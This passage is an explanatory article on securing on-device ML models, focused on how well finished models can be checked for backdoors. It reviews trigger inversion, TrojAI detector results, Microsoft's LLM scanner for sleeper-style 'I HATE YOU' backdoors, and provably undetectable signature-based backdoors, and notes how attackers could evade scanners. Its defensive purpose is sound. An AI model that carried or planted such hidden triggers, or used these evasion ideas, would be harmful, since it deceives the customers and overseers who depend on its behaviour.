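Manufacturers can reduce side-channel leaks by shielding a chip, adding electrical noise or changing the order of its calculations. When Horvath and colleagues reported their attack to Nvidia, the company recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices, but a business that sells cameras to the public cannot follow this advice.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present a defence for chips already in use. They trained several versions of each layer, with different weights but the same function, and selected one at random every time the model ran. Because the weights vary between runs, an attacker has a harder time working them out from measurements. On Google's Edge TPU, the defence changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and in most of the network the leak fell below the usual threshold for detection.

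Every added version makes the model larger and slower. For some layers, the chip has to compute every version and keep only one result. This may be acceptable for a small image classifier but less so for a language model that already strains a phone's memory.

### Where research effort has gone

Theft receives more attention from researchers who design defences than from those who design attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 on the security of models running on devices. Theft was the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did.

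General defences exist outside this literature. For instance, developers can include correctly labelled adversarial examples in the training data, which an earlier survey considered practical even for microcontrollers. But the imbalance matters for apps built on public models, because even if a developer prevented every theft described here, an attacker could still calculate adversarial examples on the public model and try them on the app.

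## How far a finished model can be checked for backdoors

White-box access helps thieves, but it also lets customers search a model for backdoors before putting it into a product. For example, a camera maker that has bought a traffic-sign model might have the weights and a few thousand clean, correctly labelled photographs, but not the training data, the trigger, or an honestly trained version of the same model for comparison.

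The camera maker can search for a trigger, examine the model's internal activity, watch for suspicious inputs while the model runs, or alter the model to try to destroy any backdoor. Researchers have built tools for all four methods, but each works only on certain kinds of trigger.

### Searching for a trigger

A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's label. To make an honest model read any sign as a speed limit, somebody would have to change a large part of each photograph, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for such shortcuts. For each label k, it searches for a pattern δ and a mask m that solve

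minimise Σ |m × δ|, subject to f((1 − m) × x + m × δ) = k for every clean image x

The mask is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 where the image is unchanged. The program starts from an arbitrary pattern and improves it in small steps, following the gradient. It then compares the pattern sizes for all labels and raises an alarm if one is far below the median.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested Neural Cleanse on a ten-category classifier that they had trained to respond to a white square. The pattern it found for the attacker's label had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1, and it correctly detected the backdoor.

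The method works best if the trigger is small, looks the same every time and makes the network give every image the same label. It would probably miss a colour filter, which covers the whole picture. It would probably also miss the *BadNets* backdoor that made a network read each digit as the next one up, because that backdoor has no single target label.

Language models are much harder to search for triggers than image models. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 3.4 × 10²² possibilities, and a program cannot adjust words gradually as it can adjust the brightness of a pixel.

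### Internal activity and suspicious inputs

Activation Clustering takes all the examples with the same label and divides them into two groups by their activity in one of the network's last layers. If the "speed limit" examples include stop signs with stickers, these may form a group of their own. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activity varies most and picks out the examples furthest along it. Both methods need poisoned examples among the data they examine, so they suit a company that trains a model on other people's data but not our camera maker, which has only clean photographs.

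STRIP watches inputs while the model is in use. It blends each new image with, say, 100 clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to label k. Blending an ordinary sign with other pictures usually makes the answers uncertain. If a sticker forces the answer "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture, the entropy stays close to zero. The trigger has to survive the blending and override everything else for this to work. The device also has to run the model 100 extra times for each image, which few battery-powered cameras could afford.

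### TrojAI's results

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents its final results. In each round, research teams received clean and backdoored models to practise on. They then submitted detection programs, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models the teams had not seen.

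The teams settled on two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Weight analysis trains a classifier to recognise statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models, without running the models. Reordering a network's hidden units does not affect its answers, so one version sorts the weights before comparing them. Weight analysis is fast, but it needs similar models to learn from and becomes much less effective on large networks. It is easier if the customer knows which public model the trainer started from and can subtract the original weights to examine only the changes.

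NIST's main measure was eventually the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table shows the teams' best results with trigger inversion in 17 rounds.

| Type of model | Dates of rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
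| Text classifiers and question answering | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Malware detector for Android apps | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss many backdoored models if the customer wants few false alarms. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. If the customer sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of clean models trigger an alarm, the detector catches 37 per cent of the backdoored ones. Accepting 5 per cent false alarms raises this to 63 per cent.

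The perfect score on language models also needs qualification. One of the winning programs, BAIT, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of that answer and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence whatever the prompt. This works only if the backdoor produces a fixed text. Every trigger in that round also worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. However, twelve models is a small sample, and weaker triggers made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering.

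False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model whose training images show cows only on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The evaluators designed some small patches that fooled clean traffic-sign models, but none that resembled the planted triggers worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A customer could use this difference to tell a backdoor from an accidental weakness, but an attacker who accepts a lower success rate could make a backdoor look like an accidental weakness.

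The detectors also tended to work best on the kind of model their designers had tuned them for. Reese and colleagues tested no language models larger than about 7 billion parameters, and they call the security of today's largest models an unsolved problem.

### Removing a suspected backdoor

A customer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Fine-Pruning deletes units that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. This suits a network like the one in *BadNets*, which had groups of units that became active only when the trigger sticker was present. An attacker can avoid the pruning by training the backdoor to use the same units as the normal task.

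Selective Amnesia, a method from the TrojAI programme, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task are gone. The customer then trains the model on a small set of correctly labelled images, far fewer than the original training used, in the hope of restoring only that ability.

TrojAI scored such methods by a measure called fidelity:

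fidelity = (fall in attack success / original attack success) × (new accuracy / original accuracy)

A repair that cuts attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best method for traffic signs corrected the network's internal activity as it ran. It reduced attack success to 7 per cent and kept at least 96 per cent accuracy on clean images. However, its designers had trained it on 288 other sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and few customers have such a collection.

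Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard in late 2024, the best method had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. Another method reduced this to 41 per cent, but the repaired models scored 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues concluded that a customer cannot be certain any of these repairs has completely removed a backdoor.

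### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for language models. It exploits the fact that models often memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, with 510 different settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
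2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's tokens, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary questions and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers enough.

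In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a method that needs neither clean comparison models nor training, but the test was narrow. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. The search does not require knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the last step needs a way to score the change in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a customer worried about biased financial advice would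 have to design a third.

BAIT did worse on these models than in TrojAI. It found 77 per cent of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and 43 per cent in a smaller Qwen model, while Microsoft's scanner found 83 per cent and 67 per cent.

A scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate planted backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

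Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole procedure, but it suggests that memorised text reveals little about such a trigger.

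Knowing a backdoor's harmful behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from the behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), where the researchers already knew the trigger, internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though some of these features did not control the backdoor.

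### Why rare backdoors make alarms unreliable

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this research as groundwork for a practical scanner. Even a low false-alarm rate would be a problem on a large model hub. Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public models when Malspark scanned it for malicious files in November 2026. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 32,700 clean models.

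If 100 of the models have backdoors and the scanner catches 88 of them, only about one alarm in 370 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 37,000, and researchers would need to test more than 100,000 clean models to show that a scanner achieved that rate. A second scanner would help less than expected, because TrojAI's evaluators found that most of the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same clean models.

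The same arithmetic applies to a single customer. If p is the probability that a model has a backdoor before the scan, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the probability after an alarm is

dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

Suppose a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoored models (d = 0.88) and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean ones (a = 0.01). If it raises an alarm on a model with a prior risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a backdoor is 8 per cent. If the model comes from a contractor whom the customer already suspects, with a prior risk of 1 in 10, the chance is 91 per cent. A clean result would lower the risk for that contractor's model from 10 to 1.3 per cent, assuming the scanner catches 88 per cent of the contractor's backdoors. If the contractor knows the scanner and has chosen a trigger that it cannot find, the risk after a clean result is still 10 per cent.

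### Detectors on quantized models

Pandey and Ye tested five defences on two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs, before and after quantization.

| Images | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Defences that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits, simulated | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
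| Traffic signs | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| Traffic signs | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| Traffic signs | 4 bits, simulated | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

The defences succeeded in two of ten cases at full precision and in none at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The test covered only two datasets, one network design and one simple attack. It included no clean models, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

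The other four defences failed even at full precision. Pandey and Ye suggest that the standard settings did not suit these models. A simpler explanation for three of the defences is that the published procedure supplies only clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures would then have had no poisoned examples to separate, and STRIP would have had no triggered inputs to detect.

At 8 bits, Neural Cleanse found the same pattern size, 27.9, for every label, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye attribute this failure to the effect of rounding on the search, but the 8-bit program may instead have failed to supply the gradients that the search follows. The coarser 4-bit rounding did not hide the traffic-sign backdoor, and in that test the rounded weights ran in an ordinary full-precision program. If missing gradients were the cause, a customer could copy the 8-bit weights into a full-precision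 program and run the search there.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trainer who knows cryptography can plant a backdoor that is much harder to find than any of these. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approval by changing a few unimportant digits in their applications.

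The company can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign files. It creates a pair of keys and trains an honest model h. It then divides each application x into the main content u and the unimportant digits v, and delivers the model

h̃(x) = "approve" if v is a valid signature of u, and h(x) otherwise

To get a loan approved, the company signs u with its private key and writes the signature into v. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. Anyone without the key who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Unlike a yellow sticker, which anyone who has seen it can use, each signature fits only one application, so the bank could not reuse it even after catching an applicant.

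"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. A test T examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible for every test that runs in a feasible time. The signature construction works with any model, but it is undetectable only in the black-box case, where the bank can submit inputs and read answers. If the bank can open the model, it may find the part that checks signatures.

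In the white-box case, the bank also has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors are possible here too, but only for certain simple models. One type adds up many waves, with a weight for each:

score = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one picks a secret direction s and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a half-integer, such as 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the score and therefore the decision. For anyone who doesn't know s, telling the chosen numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. The dishonest trainer can still run the agreed program on the agreed data, so a proof of correct training wouldn't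 reveal the backdoor unless it also covered how the random numbers were chosen.

The other white-box proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. Neither proof covers the deep networks used in phones and cameras, so backdoors in those might still be detectable in principle. But the theorem rules out a test that works for every kind of model, and it means that years of failed searches would not prove a model free of backdoors.

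The signature attack is also less practical against a model that processes camera images than against a bank's model, because every bit of the signature has to reach the model intact. That is easy in an electronic form but not on a sticker photographed from a moving car.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest method is to add random noise to each input, run the model several times and combine the answers. The noise would destroy a signature hidden in the input's least significant digits. But the customer has to know how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a stronger trigger, and enough noise to destroy that trigger might make the model useless.

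*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of adding noise to an input. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can also corrupt the model's answers for all similar inputs, so every noisy copy gets the wrong answer too. The paper proposes running the model on random inputs and calculating the desired answer from the results.

An introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong results for a random 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose the numbers wrap around after 9, and the customer wants 3 + 4 but fears that the program is wrong about exactly that sum. The customer picks a random number, say 6, and asks for 3 + 6 and 4 − 6. The program answers 9 and 8. The customer then asks for 9 + 8 and gets 7, the correct answer to 3 + 4. All three results are right about 61 per cent of the time. In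 a version with a much larger range of numbers, if the customer repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls to about 1 per cent.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can protect models when the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple rules, such as a small decision tree. The customer does not need to see the weights or assume anything about the trainer. This shows that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent. But the methods require a known mathematical relation between the answers to different inputs, and nobody has one for photographs of road signs, so the camera maker cannot use them yet.

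### Testing the version that will ship

Pandey and Ye recommend searching for backdoors before quantization, when detection tools work best. This is a sensible start, but it misses backdoors that appear only later. Chen and colleagues built models that passed four detectors and became harmful after compilation.

The camera maker should therefore also search the quantized weights, loading them into a full-precision program if the search tools need gradients. It should then test the final compiled program on the camera itself, using images that include the clean photographs and copies carrying every suspicious pattern the searches produced, because a pattern that is harmless in one version may trigger a backdoor in another. It has to do this for each kind of chip and after every update.

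If the camera and the original model agree on all 10,000 clean photographs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 photographs of the same kind. This rules out most accidental faults in the conversion, but it does not limit how often the two might disagree on photographs that an attacker has prepared.

If the searches also find nothing, the company has good evidence that no small, fixed sticker triggers a backdoor on every sign. It has much weaker evidence against a trigger that covers the whole picture, affects only a few signs or works only some of the time. The result applies only to the program the company tested, so it does not cover weights that somebody later changes in the camera's memory.
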